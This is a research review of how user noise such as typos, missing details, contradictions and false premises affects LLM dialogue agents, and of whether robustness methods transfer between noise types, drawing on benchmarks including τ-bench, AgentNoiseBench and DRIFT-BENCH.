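# Do Methods That Make Dialogue Agents Robust to One Kind of User Noise Work for Others?

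## What is user noise, and what would show that a fix generalises?

A dialogue agent is a program that converses with a person in ordinary language and carries out tasks for them, such as booking a flight or returning a purchase. Developers build current agents by connecting a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to tools, which are functions that look up or change records in a database. Much of the training and testing of these agents assumes clear, cooperative users, but real users leave things out, mistype, contradict themselves and believe things that are false. User noise is anything in a user's messages that makes the intended request harder to recover, whether or not it is deliberate.

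Researchers have proposed handling user noise with instructions in the agent's prompt, software that cleans up messages before the agent reads them, clarifying questions, and training on deliberately degraded dialogues. Most of these methods target one or a few kinds of noise. To determine whether they help with other kinds, researchers need some agreement on what counts as a kind.

### How researchers test an agent

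Human testers cost money and behave differently each time, so most tests use a user simulator, a second language model that plays the user with a fixed goal. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives the simulator a hidden instruction and has it talk to a shop's or an airline's agent. A task counts as a success only if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the facts the user wanted. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends this design to technical support for phones. The simulated user also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, and the test checks whether the phone ends up working.

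Yao and colleagues deliberately removed ambiguity from their tasks. In one task, the simulator plays a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. The instruction specifies what she prefers if the shop allows only the return or the exchange, so that every successful conversation leaves the database in the same state. The team ran each shop task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and rewrote any ambiguous instructions. The simulated user may still reveal details one at a time. "Clean" users in this literature are therefore clear and consistent about what they want, but their first message may well be incomplete, so an agent trained with them already gets some practice at asking for missing details.

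They are also less clean than the name suggests. Barres and colleagues found that the simulator made errors in 40% of the shop conversations they checked, and critical errors in 12%. The rates were lower for telephone support, at 16% and 6%, where the phone's actual state constrains what the simulated user can report. In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind both benchmarks, released a successor, τ³-bench, which adds tests of voice conversation and document search. The release also corrected some of the older tasks, so scores from before and after it may not be comparable.

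### One request in six forms

Suppose that on Tuesday 9 June a customer wants a particular seat on a particular flight. The table shows this invented request in one clean form and five noisy ones.

| Form | Message | What an ideal agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Book one economy seat from Boston to Denver on Friday 12 June, on the 8 a.m. nonstop, and charge my Visa. | Makes the booking, after whatever confirmation the airline's rules require. |
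| Surface error | Bok one econmy seat form Boston to Denvr on Firday 12 June, on the 8 am nonstp, and chrage my Visa. | Exactly the same, with no extra question. |
| Underspecified | Book one economy seat from Boston to Denver on the 8 a.m. nonstop, and charge my Visa. | Asks for the date, unless the conversation or the account already supplies it. |
| Ambiguous | Book one economy seat from Boston to Denver next Friday, on the 8 a.m. nonstop, and charge my Visa. | Asks whether the customer means 12 June or 19 June. |
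| Contradictory | Book one economy seat from Boston to Denver on Friday 12 June, on the 8 a.m. nonstop, and charge my Visa. I can't leave before noon that day. | Points out the clash, lists the afternoon flights, and lets the customer choose. |
| False premise | Book one economy seat from Boston to Denver on Friday 12 June, on the 8 a.m. nonstop, and use the credit from the trip I cancelled in March. | Looks up the account, finds no credit, reports this, and books nothing until the customer picks another way to pay. |

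The boundaries need some care. A surface error is a fault of form that leaves the meaning recoverable from the text. If the customer's finger slips and 12 June becomes 21 June, nothing in the message gives the mistake away, and cleverer reading will not help. (The weekday would, which is one reason people say "Friday 12 June".)

Underspecification and ambiguity are closely related. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the message and its context don't determine a single sequence of actions, which covers both the missing date and "next Friday". The distinction is still useful because the agent has to notice a gap and ask an open question when the date is missing, whereas with "next Friday" it has to notice that a date which looks complete has two readings. Contradiction also differs from a change of mind. A customer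 who writes "actually, make it Saturday" has replaced an earlier wish, and the agent should follow the new one. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) tests changes of intent as a separate condition. It also combines several faults in a single request, on the ground that testing them one at a time can overestimate robustness, because an agent may recover as soon as it resolves the only uncertainty it faces.

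### Where the classifications disagree

*Sources of Noise in Dialogue and How to Deal with Them* (Chen and Yu, 2022) gives the oldest of the main classifications, which predates agents of this sort. Five annotators read samples from ten dialogue datasets and tallied what went wrong. The paper separates training noise, such as wrong labels in the data, from inference noise, which arises when people use the finished system. Only inference noise overlaps with user noise. Some of it consists of requests the system never learned to handle, such as a question about frequent-flyer miles put to an agent that can only make and change reservations. The rest is classed as dialogue breakdown, in which the request is within the system's range but unclear because of an ambiguous reference, a paraphrase that is too short, too wordy or beside the point, or a text error such as a typo or speech-recognition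 mistake. The experiments measured the damage done by corrupted training data, comparing GPT-2 models trained on clean data with models trained on data in which a tenth of the examples were corrupted. They differ from noisy training in the later sense, which degrades user messages on purpose in the hope of a benefit.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the noise types in *AgentNoiseBench* from logs of conversations between users and agents, keeping those that were both common and harmful. Five are on the user's side: ambiguous instructions, inconsistent instructions, redundant information, topic drift, and boundary probing, in which the user deliberately tests the limits of what the agent knows. A language model produces the noise by rewriting messages under a prompt that the team tuned to harm a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while leaving the task solvable.

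The benchmark's labels are imprecise. It defines ambiguous instructions as underspecified or lacking explicit constraints, which merges two of the forms in the table above. In the published example of an inconsistent instruction, a traveller thinks the baggage allowance is "either one or three suitcases" and asks the agent to confirm, which expresses uncertainty rather than a contradiction. Other items in the benchmark may fit the definition better, but its results for "inconsistent" users can't simply be read as results about contradiction. Typos appear only among the ideas for future work.

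Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT-BENCH*, worked from theory. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in conversation expect one another to be relevant, to say enough, to be truthful and to be clear; he called these the maxims of Relation, Quantity, Quality and Manner. Each of the benchmark's four flaws breaks one of them:

- A flaw of intention breaks Relation. The user muses about technology shares before asking how many nations won no silver medals.
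- A flaw of parameter breaks Quantity. A question about how often Brazil scored leaves out the date of the match.
- A flaw of premise breaks Quality. The user asks about films from a festival that never took place. Here the team also draws on J. L. Austin, who held that an utterance can perform an action only if certain background conditions hold.
- A flaw of expression breaks Manner. The user asks for news from "the past moon cycle" instead of the last month.

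The scheme is tidier than the earlier ones, but it has some inconsistencies and gaps. Its definition of a parameter flaw includes requests cluttered with distracting information, yet the irrelevant remark about shares is classed as a flaw of intention. "Moon cycle" is an odd phrase, but most readers will immediately understand that it means "month", so its effect is closer to that of a typo than to that of "next Friday". The scheme also has no separate category for contradictions.

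| What is wrong with the message | Chen and Yu | Wang and colleagues | Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, speech-recognition errors | Text perturbation | No type | No type; expression is nearest |
| A needed detail is missing | Paraphrasing (simplification) | Ambiguous | Parameter |
| Two plausible readings | Ambiguous meaning | Ambiguous | Expression |
| Two statements clash | No type for users | Inconsistent | No type |
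| The request rests on a falsehood | No type; unseen entities or novel queries are nearest | No type; boundary probing is nearest | Premise |
| Irrelevant material | Paraphrasing (verbosity) | Redundant information, topic drift | Intention, sometimes parameter |

Other papers group user noise in still other ways. *ReIn* (2026), which studies how agents recover from conversational errors, counts inconsistencies within a message as ambiguous requests, along with unclear pronouns. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts spelling, grammar and ambiguity into a single group called general noise. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) classifies user behaviour over a whole conversation, and one of its families consists of users who merely fail to volunteer a correction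 when the agent goes wrong. These users are hard to serve even though none of their messages contains noise.

The labels given to noise determine what counts as transfer. Suppose a team trains an agent on intention flaws from one benchmark and finds that it improves on redundant information from another. This looks like generalisation because the labels differ, but both kinds of noise consist largely of irrelevant material, so the agent may have met little that was new. Conversely, a benchmark that puts missing details and double meanings under one label cannot show whether training on one helps with the other.

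### Three kinds of response

For questions of transfer it seems more useful to group the noise by what the agent has to do about it.

When a message contains surface errors, rambling or irrelevant asides, the agent must recover the meaning. Everything it needs is in the message, so a question would only waste the user's time. When a request is underspecified or ambiguous, the agent must get the missing information from the user, the account, the database or an earlier turn. When the user contradicts themselves or relies on a false premise, the agent must resolve the conflict between two statements or between a statement and the facts. Agents typically fail here by choosing one side without telling the user, for example by booking an 8 a.m. flight when the user also said noon.

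The same request can belong to different groups depending on context. A booking that names no payment card is underspecified if the account lists three cards but clear if it lists one. Problems within a group can also differ in how an agent detects them. An agent can spot the clash between 8 a.m. and noon by reading, but it has to look up the travel credit to discover that the credit does not exist.

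The grouping also affects scoring, because some kinds of noise can change the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues' formal definition of robustness has one term for consistency between the answers to the original and the disturbed input, and treats separately the cases in which the disturbance changes the correct answer. Typos never change it, so a misspelled request should produce the same final database as the clean request. A false premise may change it. For example, if the customer has no credit and will not pay any other way, the right outcome is no booking.

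Benchmarks that inject noise into existing tasks mostly avoid this difficulty. Wang and colleagues require every noisy task to stay solvable. Bao and colleagues give their simulator both the original and the degraded request, so that it can steer the agent back to the true goal when the agent asks. In such a test, the user can drop a false premise, such as the imaginary festival, and the original question still has its answer. Cases where the agent should end by refusing need a different answer key.

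Methods also tend to suit one kind of response. A spelling corrector can repair "Denvr" but cannot supply a date that nobody mentioned. Clarifying questions suit several kinds. The five forms that Bao and colleagues give their agents include asking for a missing value, offering a choice of readings, reporting an obstacle and proposing a way round it. The last two help settle conflicts. They measure the benefit as clarification gain, which is success with questions allowed minus success without them on the same noisy tasks. Methods probably transfer better between kinds of noise that call for the same response, but this remains a conjecture until someone fills in a table like the one below.

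### What would count as transfer

Take several copies of one model and train each on a different kind of dialogue: one on clean users, one on users who make typos, and so on. Then test every copy on every kind of user. Write S(i, j) for the success rate of the agent trained on noise i and tested on noise j. The transfer from i to j is

T(i, j) = S(i, j) − S(clean, j),

the gain on noise j over an agent that had the same amount of clean training. The numbers below are invented.

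| Trained on | Clean users | Typos | Underspecified | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80 | 70 | 55 | 45 |
| Typos | 79 | 77 | 55 | 44 |
| Underspecified | 78 | 69 | 68 | 50 |
| Contradictory | 77 | 70 | 59 | 60 |

Training on typos raises success with typos from 70 to 77. Like most published results, this shows that the method works on the noise it was built for. The same training leaves success with underspecified requests at 55 and lowers success with contradictory ones by a point. Training on underspecified requests raises success with contradictory users from 45 to 50, a transfer of 5 points, perhaps because the agent has learned to stop and ask. Training on contradictory users raises success with underspecified requests by 4 points, but transfer need not be similar in both directions. The column for clean users shows how much each kind of training lowers success for people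 who write clearly.

A method that involves training should be compared with an agent trained on the same amount of clean data. If a team adds 5,000 noisy dialogues to 5,000 clean ones and compares the result with an agent trained on the 5,000 clean ones alone, any gain may come from twice as much practice with the booking tools. The proper baseline is an agent trained on 10,000 clean dialogues, from the same starting model and over the same range of tasks. For a method without training, such as a prompt or a spelling corrector, the baseline is the same agent without it.

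Developers seldom train on only one kind of noise, so a more practical test is to hold one kind out of training and test the agent on it. With five types, a team can train five agents, each on a different four, and test each agent on the type left out of its training. Rotating the held-out type guards against a lucky result, since any single type might happen to resemble one of the others. Poor classification can still undermine the test. If the "ambiguous" training messages include some with missing details, then missing details are not held out, even if the test set labels them as a separate type.

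Research on image recognition gives a reason not to assume that robustness to one kind of noise transfers to others. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that, with a few exceptions, image classifiers trained on some artificial corruptions were robust to those corruptions but not to others. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that robustness to one kind of disturbance sometimes made a model worse at handling another. The parallel is loose because a dialogue agent, unlike an image classifier, can ask the user what they meant.

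### New tasks, intensities and simulators

Papers on robustness often claim that a method "generalises" after varying something other than the kind of noise. For example, an agent trained on mistyped airline requests may also cope with mistyped telephone-support requests. This transfer across tasks is useful to know about, but it is not evidence that the agent can handle another kind of noise, such as contradiction.

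The severity of noise is separate from its type. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) separated the two for images by giving every type of corruption five levels of severity. The equivalent for dialogue would be one typo in a message against ten, or one missing detail against three. Raising the severity tests how much of one type of noise an agent can handle, not whether its skill applies to another type. However, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* concludes that whether robustness seems to carry over between types can depend on how strong the disturbances are, and recommends testing a wide range of strengths.

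An agent may also learn the habits of a particular simulator, since two language models told to play the same vague customer will be vague in different ways. Switching from a simulator to human users is a larger change. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) isolates that change by replacing the simulator with human participants on τ-bench while keeping the agent and the scoring the same. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for human ones in tests of this kind. Changing the type of noise and the simulator together makes a test harder, but if the agent fails, it is impossible to tell which change was responsible.

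### A smaller drop is not higher success

Many studies summarise robustness as the drop in task success from clean users to noisy ones, for the same agent and tasks. This drop can shrink even when the agent does no better with noisy users. Suppose a clean-trained agent succeeds with 80% of clean users and 60% of noisy ones, while a noise-trained agent succeeds with 70% and 59%. A paper could truthfully report that noisy training nearly halved the drop, from 20 points to 11, although success fell by 10 points with clean users and by 1 point with noisy ones.

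The noise-trained agent does worse than the clean-trained agent whatever the mix of users. If a share p of users is noisy, the clean-trained agent succeeds 80 − 20p per cent of the time and the noise-trained agent 70 − 11p per cent. The difference, 10 − 9p percentage points, favours clean training even when every user is noisy. Expressing the drop in success as a proportion still makes the noise-trained agent look more robust. Bao and colleagues use one minus the ratio of noisy to clean success, which in this example is 25% for the clean-trained agent and about 16% for the noise-trained agent.

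A model can lose fewer points to user noise than another model and still score lower with noise. When Wang and colleagues added user noise to τ²-bench, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell by only 2 points, from 70% to 68%, while that of the newer GPT-5.2 fell by 9, from 81% to 72%. Judged by the drop, o3 is much more robust, but GPT-5.2 still scored 4 points higher with noise.

For this reason, the transfer formula above uses success with noisy users rather than the drop. A small transfer could still be due to chance. On τ-bench's 115 shop tasks, an agent that solves about 60% in a single run has a standard error of roughly 4.6 points, so researchers would need to repeat the runs or use many more tasks to detect a transfer of 2 or 3 points.

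## Which kinds of noise hurt agents most?

Several research groups have added different kinds of noise to users' messages and compared how much each kind hurts existing models. Those that also tried a remedy tested it only on the noise it was built for, so their results don't show whether remedies transfer to other kinds. The results do bear on whether agents have one general ability to cope with difficult users or several separate ones. If agents that handle contradictions well also tend to handle missing details well, a single fix looks more plausible.

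The groups disagree about which noise is worst, and much of the disagreement comes from how they built their tests.

### AgentNoiseBench

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues reported results for 24 models, all tested with noise written using the same prompt, which the team had tuned against a reference agent. They also tested tool noise, meaning faults in what an agent's tools return, such as a failed call, a truncated record or a false figure.

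The tasks came from τ²-Bench, VitaBench (a set of consumer tasks such as ordering a delivery) and two collections of search questions. The search questions involve no conversation, so the team tested them only with tool noise. The team used a quarter of the tasks in each scenario of the two conversational benchmarks and ran each four times.

Noise lowered success by an average of 20.8% relative to the clean score. This average combines user noise and tool noise, so it is a poor guide to the effect of either. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for each separately.

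| Model | τ²-Bench: clean | User noise | Tool noise | VitaBench: clean | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 72 | 61 | 53 | 45 | 45 |
| Qwen3-Max, thinking | 87 | 78 | 56 | 47 | 40 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 73 | 65 | 57 | 51 | 41 | 41 |
| o3 | 70 | 68 | 57 | 50 | 44 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56 | 50 | 30 | 41 | 33 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 47 | 37 | 31 | 25 | 20 | 17 |
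| Average of all 25 configurations | 63.6 | 56.5 | 41.8 | 41.4 | 33.5 | 31.8 |

On τ²-Bench, tool noise lowered scores by about 22 points and user noise by about 7. Wang and colleagues argue that tool noise does more harm because an agent can often repair a muddled request from its general knowledge of what people want, but a tool's output is its only evidence about the state of a booking. They add that the user simulator, which is variable and hard to control, may also contribute to the gap. On VitaBench the gap nearly disappears, with tool noise lowering scores by about 10 points and user noise by about 8, so only τ²-Bench supports the finding that tool noise is much worse.

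Tuning the noise against a reference agent does not seem to have made it especially hard for that agent. The team names o3 as an example of a reference agent, but o3 lost only 2 points to user noise on τ²-Bench.

### Is contradiction really the worst?

In their summary, Wang and colleagues say that contradictory instructions do the most damage of the five kinds of user noise and that ambiguity does only limited damage. Their detailed tables cover four scenarios, and the averages over the 16 or 17 models in each table don't match that summary.

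| User noise | Airline | Retail | Delivery | In-store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 72 | 38 | 55 |
| Ambiguous | 58 | 54 | 35 | 39 |
| Inconsistent | 57 | 58 | 39 | 37 |
| Redundant information | 56 | 64 | 42 | 44 |
| Topic drift | 58 | 62 | 43 | 49 |
| Boundary probing | 72 | 66 | 44 | 50 |

In the retail scenario, ambiguity was the most harmful kind of noise for all 17 models. Contradiction was narrowly the worst in the in-store scenario, and in the airline scenario four of the five kinds were within 2 points of each other. Across the four scenarios, ambiguity lowered scores by about 13 points and contradiction by about 11. The figures the team reports do not support calling ambiguity mild, though the team's summary may draw on scenarios for which they give no breakdown.

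The finer differences are also hard to trust. All the airline scores are multiples of 1/48, which fits 12 tasks run four times each. For all 16 models, the airline score under boundary probing is identical to the clean score. In the delivery scenario, four kinds of noise appear to raise success, probably because the clean scores are too low. Qwen3-Max's clean delivery score is 27.0% in the user-noise table and 47.5% in the tool-noise table.

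### Does stronger reasoning protect an agent?

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are largely unrelated. In most scenarios, "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, kept a smaller share of their clean score than other models did. The team read the models' reasoning and found that it often treated noise as a meaningful clue and built an elaborate justification around it. They attribute this to training data from which developers had removed the noise, but they have not yet tested that explanation by training a model on noisy data.

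Their comparison uses different models in each group. The τ²-Bench results allow a fairer test because they cover eight models both with and without thinking. Under tool noise, thinking increased the share of the clean score that was retained for six of the eight models. Under user noise, it increased that share for four and reduced it for four. The absolute success rate with noisy users never fell with thinking on, and it rose for six models, with the largest gain for Qwen3-Max, from 51% to 78%. Reasoning models may well rationalise noise, but on this evidence the harm does not outweigh the general benefit of thinking.

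### When missing details do the most damage

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) got a different result with their benchmark in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*. They wrote 234 tasks in 59 simulated software environments, covering areas from healthcare to travel, and gave each task one clear dialogue and six noisy rewrites. To see how common such behaviour is, they had GPT-5.4 label 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection. GPT-5.4 found difficult behaviour in 22.6% of them, most often underspecification.

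A language model wrote the six variants from separate instructions. The table shows success rates as percentages, with an average over all 19 models.

| User behaviour | How the team produces it | Average | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Clear, cooperative messages | 31 | 44 | 41 | 42 |
| Underspecification | Delete essential details such as a time, place or identity | 15 | 25 | 22 | 24 |
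| Fabricated parameters | Mention a plausible option that does not exist | 22 | 35 | 33 | 20 |
| Contradictory constraints | Add conditions that cannot all hold | 24 | 40 | 28 | 32 |
| Information overload | Bury the request in background and asides | 24 | 38 | 36 | 34 |
| Impatience and hostility | Rewrite in a rude or pressing tone | 26 | 37 | 38 | 41 |
| Goal switching | Weave in unrelated side goals | 26 | 41 | 41 | 38 |

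Underspecification halved the average score and was the worst noise for 17 of the 19 models. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.5-27B, did even worse when the user mentioned something that does not exist. Scores were low even with ideal users because an agent must make every essential tool call, in a permitted order, and leave the right final state. In the four models that the team examined closely, the most common failure was calling tools in the wrong order.

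Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger models resist noise better, which seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues. Part of the conflict comes from measuring losses as proportions. Underspecification reduced the clean scores of the five proprietary models by 45% on average and those of the seven lightweight models by 56%. But the lightweight models lost fewer percentage points (9, compared with 19) because their clean scores were lower.

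### Rewording compared with rearranging

Neither benchmark includes typos. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026), first released as *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?*, comes closest to comparing surface noise with deeper noise. Zhang and Guo tested ten models on maths problems and on questions that require facts from several documents. Most of the models were small and open, such as Llama 3.1 8B, but they also included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The study covers 68 "cells", each combining one model, one set of questions and one way of prompting the agent.

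Each question had five variants. Two changed the wording, by paraphrasing the question or swapping in synonyms. Three changed the presentation, by reordering sentences, altering the layout or inserting an irrelevant sentence. For each variant, Zhang and Guo recorded whether the agent's final answer differed from its own answer to the original question. The gap for a cell is

Δ = (average rate of changed answers after rewording) − (average rate after presentation changes).

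Rewording usually changes more of the text than a new layout does, so the comparison used variants matched by the number of characters edited from the original. The gap between rewording and layout changes averaged 19.69 percentage points and was positive in 64 of the 68 cells.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the Qwen models. Without them, it falls to 11.10 points over 48 cells, which implies an average of about 40 points in the 20 Qwen cells. Zhang and Guo also tested Qwen2.5-14B, which they had kept out of the design, and the gap was only 1.08 points in the cells where they expected it and 0.38 in the others. They report a clear separation after pooling these cells with the earlier ones, but the earlier cells make up most of the pooled data.

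Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning of the question, in which case the agents were right to change their answers. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote the paraphrases, and another Qwen model checked that they preserved the meaning. A changed answer is not necessarily worse either, since the agent's first answer may have been wrong.

Even taken at face value, the result is weak evidence about the types of user noise in this report, because all five variants keep the original meaning, none contains a spelling mistake, and a competent paraphrase is another clear request. It does suggest that an agent unaffected by changes in layout may still be affected by changes in phrasing.

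### Requests that arrive in pieces or change

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues split complete tasks into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. By the last message, the model had all the information a single prompt would have contained. Success still fell by about 30%, according to *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026). Laban and colleagues mainly blamed a loss of reliability. The later paper points out that their simulated users are passive and do not object when the model makes a wrong assumption, whereas many real users would.

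Some of this loss occurs without any noise. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same travel problems alone and at the end of a clear conversation. The models did consistently worse in conversation, largely because the conversation had several turns. A test that compares a noisy conversation with a single clean prompt therefore overstates the effect of the noise.

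*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), a follow-up to Laban's study, also makes the user's wishes change. The simulated user may reveal a detail, revise one, or finish one task and move on to a related one. Every conversation ends with a task from an existing benchmark, so the original answer key still applies. The table shows GPT-5.5's percentage success rate when each change happens twice.

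| Conversation | School maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single complete prompt | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Details revealed gradually | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Details revised | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Tack and colleagues call switching tasks the hardest change, which holds for maths and database queries but not for web search, where switching lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 3 points and gradual disclosure lowered it by 19. The samples range from 200 maths problems to 50 software tasks, so the apparent benefit of revisions in software repair is a difference of only two tasks.

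To find the source of the difficulty, the team also restated the user's full current request at every turn of the database queries with task switches. This raised GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 75%. The score with a single prompt was 80%, so losing track of the request explains much but not all of the drop. The rest may come from the clutter of earlier turns.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, autumn 2026) has the newest models in this group of studies. It tests eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash-0731, on 414 tasks adapted from Laban's. The conditions differ by only two user messages. In terms of the flight example, a customer who has asked for Friday might clarify that request, or propose Saturday and then accept or reject the change.

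| Condition | Average success, % |
|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 91.7 |
| Task spread over several messages | 55.4 |
| Same, plus a clarification that changes nothing | 51.0 |
| Same, plus a proposed change that the user accepts | 49.9 |
| Same, plus a proposed change that the user rejects | 47.4 |

A rejected change lowered scores by 8 points compared with the plain conversation, even though it should have no effect. When a rejection turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer contained the rejected detail 60% of the time. In the flight example, the agent would book Saturday although the customer still wants Friday. The drop grows with repetition. In four of the models, four rejected proposals lowered scores by 21 points, compared with 8 points for four harmless clarifications.

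The models behind these averages differed widely, including in which kind of noise hurt them more. On programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 1 point to the harmless clarifications and 8 to a rejected change, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost 30 points to the clarifications and 7 to a rejected change.

Chen and colleagues also trained four open models on all four kinds of multi-message conversation. Each model's teacher was a frozen copy of itself that received the user's final request in a single message. Average success rose from 40% to 51%. The training covered every kind of conversation in the test, so the gain shows that the method works on the noise it was built for.

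### Why the rankings disagree

| Study | Newest models | Most damaging | Least damaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Contradiction in the summary, ambiguity in the detailed tables | Boundary probing |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | Underspecification | Goal switching, impatience |
| Tack and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Task switching, except in web search | Mostly revision |
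| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 | A rejected change | A harmless clarification |

Some of the conflict arises because similar labels describe different kinds of noise. Yang and colleagues found goal switching nearly harmless, while Tack and colleagues found task switching the most harmful noise, but the first study adds side goals that the agent can ignore and the second replaces the task. Even similar noise can rank differently, though. Shim and colleagues, in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2026), found that users who digress hurt agents the most, whereas the side goals in Yang and colleagues' study did little harm.

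A more important difference is whether the user can answer the agent's questions. In τ²-Bench, a simulated user replies, so an agent that notices a missing date can ask for it. Yang and colleagues wrote their users' messages in advance, so an agent that asks gets, at best, the next scripted message. They check that the agent can infer every detail it needs from the conversation, and they count stopping to ask as over-caution. Their underspecification score therefore measures how well an agent fills gaps by itself, and it may penalise clarifying questions that a developer would want a booking agent to ask.

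The rule that tasks must stay solvable particularly affects contradictions. Yang and colleagues add incompatible conditions to a request but keep the original final state as the correct answer. An agent can therefore pass by ignoring the new conditions and doing the original task, and can fail by pointing out the conflict and waiting. GPT-5.4 loses only 4 points under contradiction, which could reflect good judgement or inattention. Neither this benchmark nor AgentNoiseBench covers the harder case in which the user must give something up and the right outcome depends on their choice.

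The groups also apply noise at different strengths. In Wang and colleagues' published example of an ambiguous message, a traveller asks how many suitcases they may bring but leaves out "with my reservation". Almost any airline agent would ask for the reservation anyway. Yang and colleagues delete times, places and identities. Only Zhang and Guo matched severity across types of noise. Their main measure, the number of edited characters, would not suit missing information, because deleting "12 June" changes very little text but makes the booking impossible.

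The setting matters too, as the contrast between web search and database queries showed for a single model, and so does the timing of the noise. Wang and colleagues found that noise in the middle of a task hurt most models more than noise at the start or the end, perhaps because by then an agent relies on the information it already has and checks new information less. Contradictions could easily rank differently against other kinds of noise in a benchmark that puts them all in the first message than in one that spreads them over the conversation.

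### One ability or several?

Agents could have a single robustness ability even if some kinds of noise hurt them more than others, because tests of one skill can vary in difficulty. But if there is only one ability, the models should rank in roughly the same order under every kind of noise.

Models that do well under one kind of noise largely do well under the others. In Yang and colleagues' results, each of the five proprietary models outperforms each of the seven lightweight ones under all six kinds of noise. Much of what looks like robustness is general competence, which also shows with ideal users.

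Models of similar strength rank differently depending on the kind of noise. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both score 41% when users switch goals, but they are 12 points apart when users contradict themselves. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores highest of all 19 models with impatient users. It beats MiniMax-M2.5 by 9 points with ideal users but trails it by 9 when users mention options that do not exist, a swing of 18 points, or about three standard errors on 234 tasks. These are the most striking pairs among many, so chance has probably exaggerated the differences, but they are consistent with Chen and colleagues' results, in which two leading models had opposite weaknesses.

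The results most likely reflect general competence plus several narrower skills, such as noticing that an option does not exist or discarding a rejected proposal. Wang and colleagues go further and call for mitigations specific to each type of noise, but their data cannot show that developers need them. A model may be weak at two skills because its training included neither, and training it on one might still improve the other.

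## Does training on one kind of corrupted text protect against another?

The most direct way to find out is to train a model on one kind of corruption and test it on others. Researchers did this with single texts, such as a sentence to translate or a question to answer, long before anyone tried it with conversations. The models in these tests can't ask what the user meant, so the results apply mainly to noise that still lets the meaning be worked out from the message alone.

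### Scrambled letters and real spelling mistakes

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Belinkov and Bisk trained models that read German, French or Czech letter by letter and translate it into English. They corrupted the training text by swapping neighbouring letters, scrambling the letters of a word, or replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. They also trained models on real mistakes, collected from sources such as Wikipedia's edit histories and language learners' essays.

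Each model coped well with the kind of corruption it was trained on. Training on fully scrambled words also helped with swapped letters, but not vice versa. Training on scrambled words, keyboard slips or real mistakes helped little with the other two, and only models trained on real mistakes translated text containing them tolerably. A model trained on a mixture of the three handled all of them and had the best average, though it was not the best on any single one.

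Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019). They randomly deleted, inserted, substituted and swapped letters in a modest share of the training text. Although their models were trained without real mistakes, they became much better at translating text that contained them and did no worse on clean text.

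The two studies differ in several ways. Karpukhin and colleagues mixed their corruptions, corrupted the text less, and chose different corruptions. Belinkov and Bisk's artificial corruptions never change the number of letters in a word, but people who misspell a word often drop or add a letter. Karpukhin and colleagues covered those cases by including deletion and insertion. The comparison can't show which difference mattered most, but the choice of corruptions suggests that the real mistakes were less new to the models than they seem, since most consist of the same four edits the models had seen in training.

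### Edits that change the answer

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, filled in a train-by-test matrix of the kind described earlier. They studied a technique in which people slightly edit a training example so that its correct answer changes, and developers then train a model on both versions. For example, a model might have to judge whether a sentence follows from a description of two children eating pizza. "The children are eating" follows, but changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the sentence contradict the description.

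Such edits change the right answer, so they aren't user noise. The experiment is still relevant to transfer because it tests whether a model that has learned to respond to edits in one part of a sentence also responds to edits in the rest.

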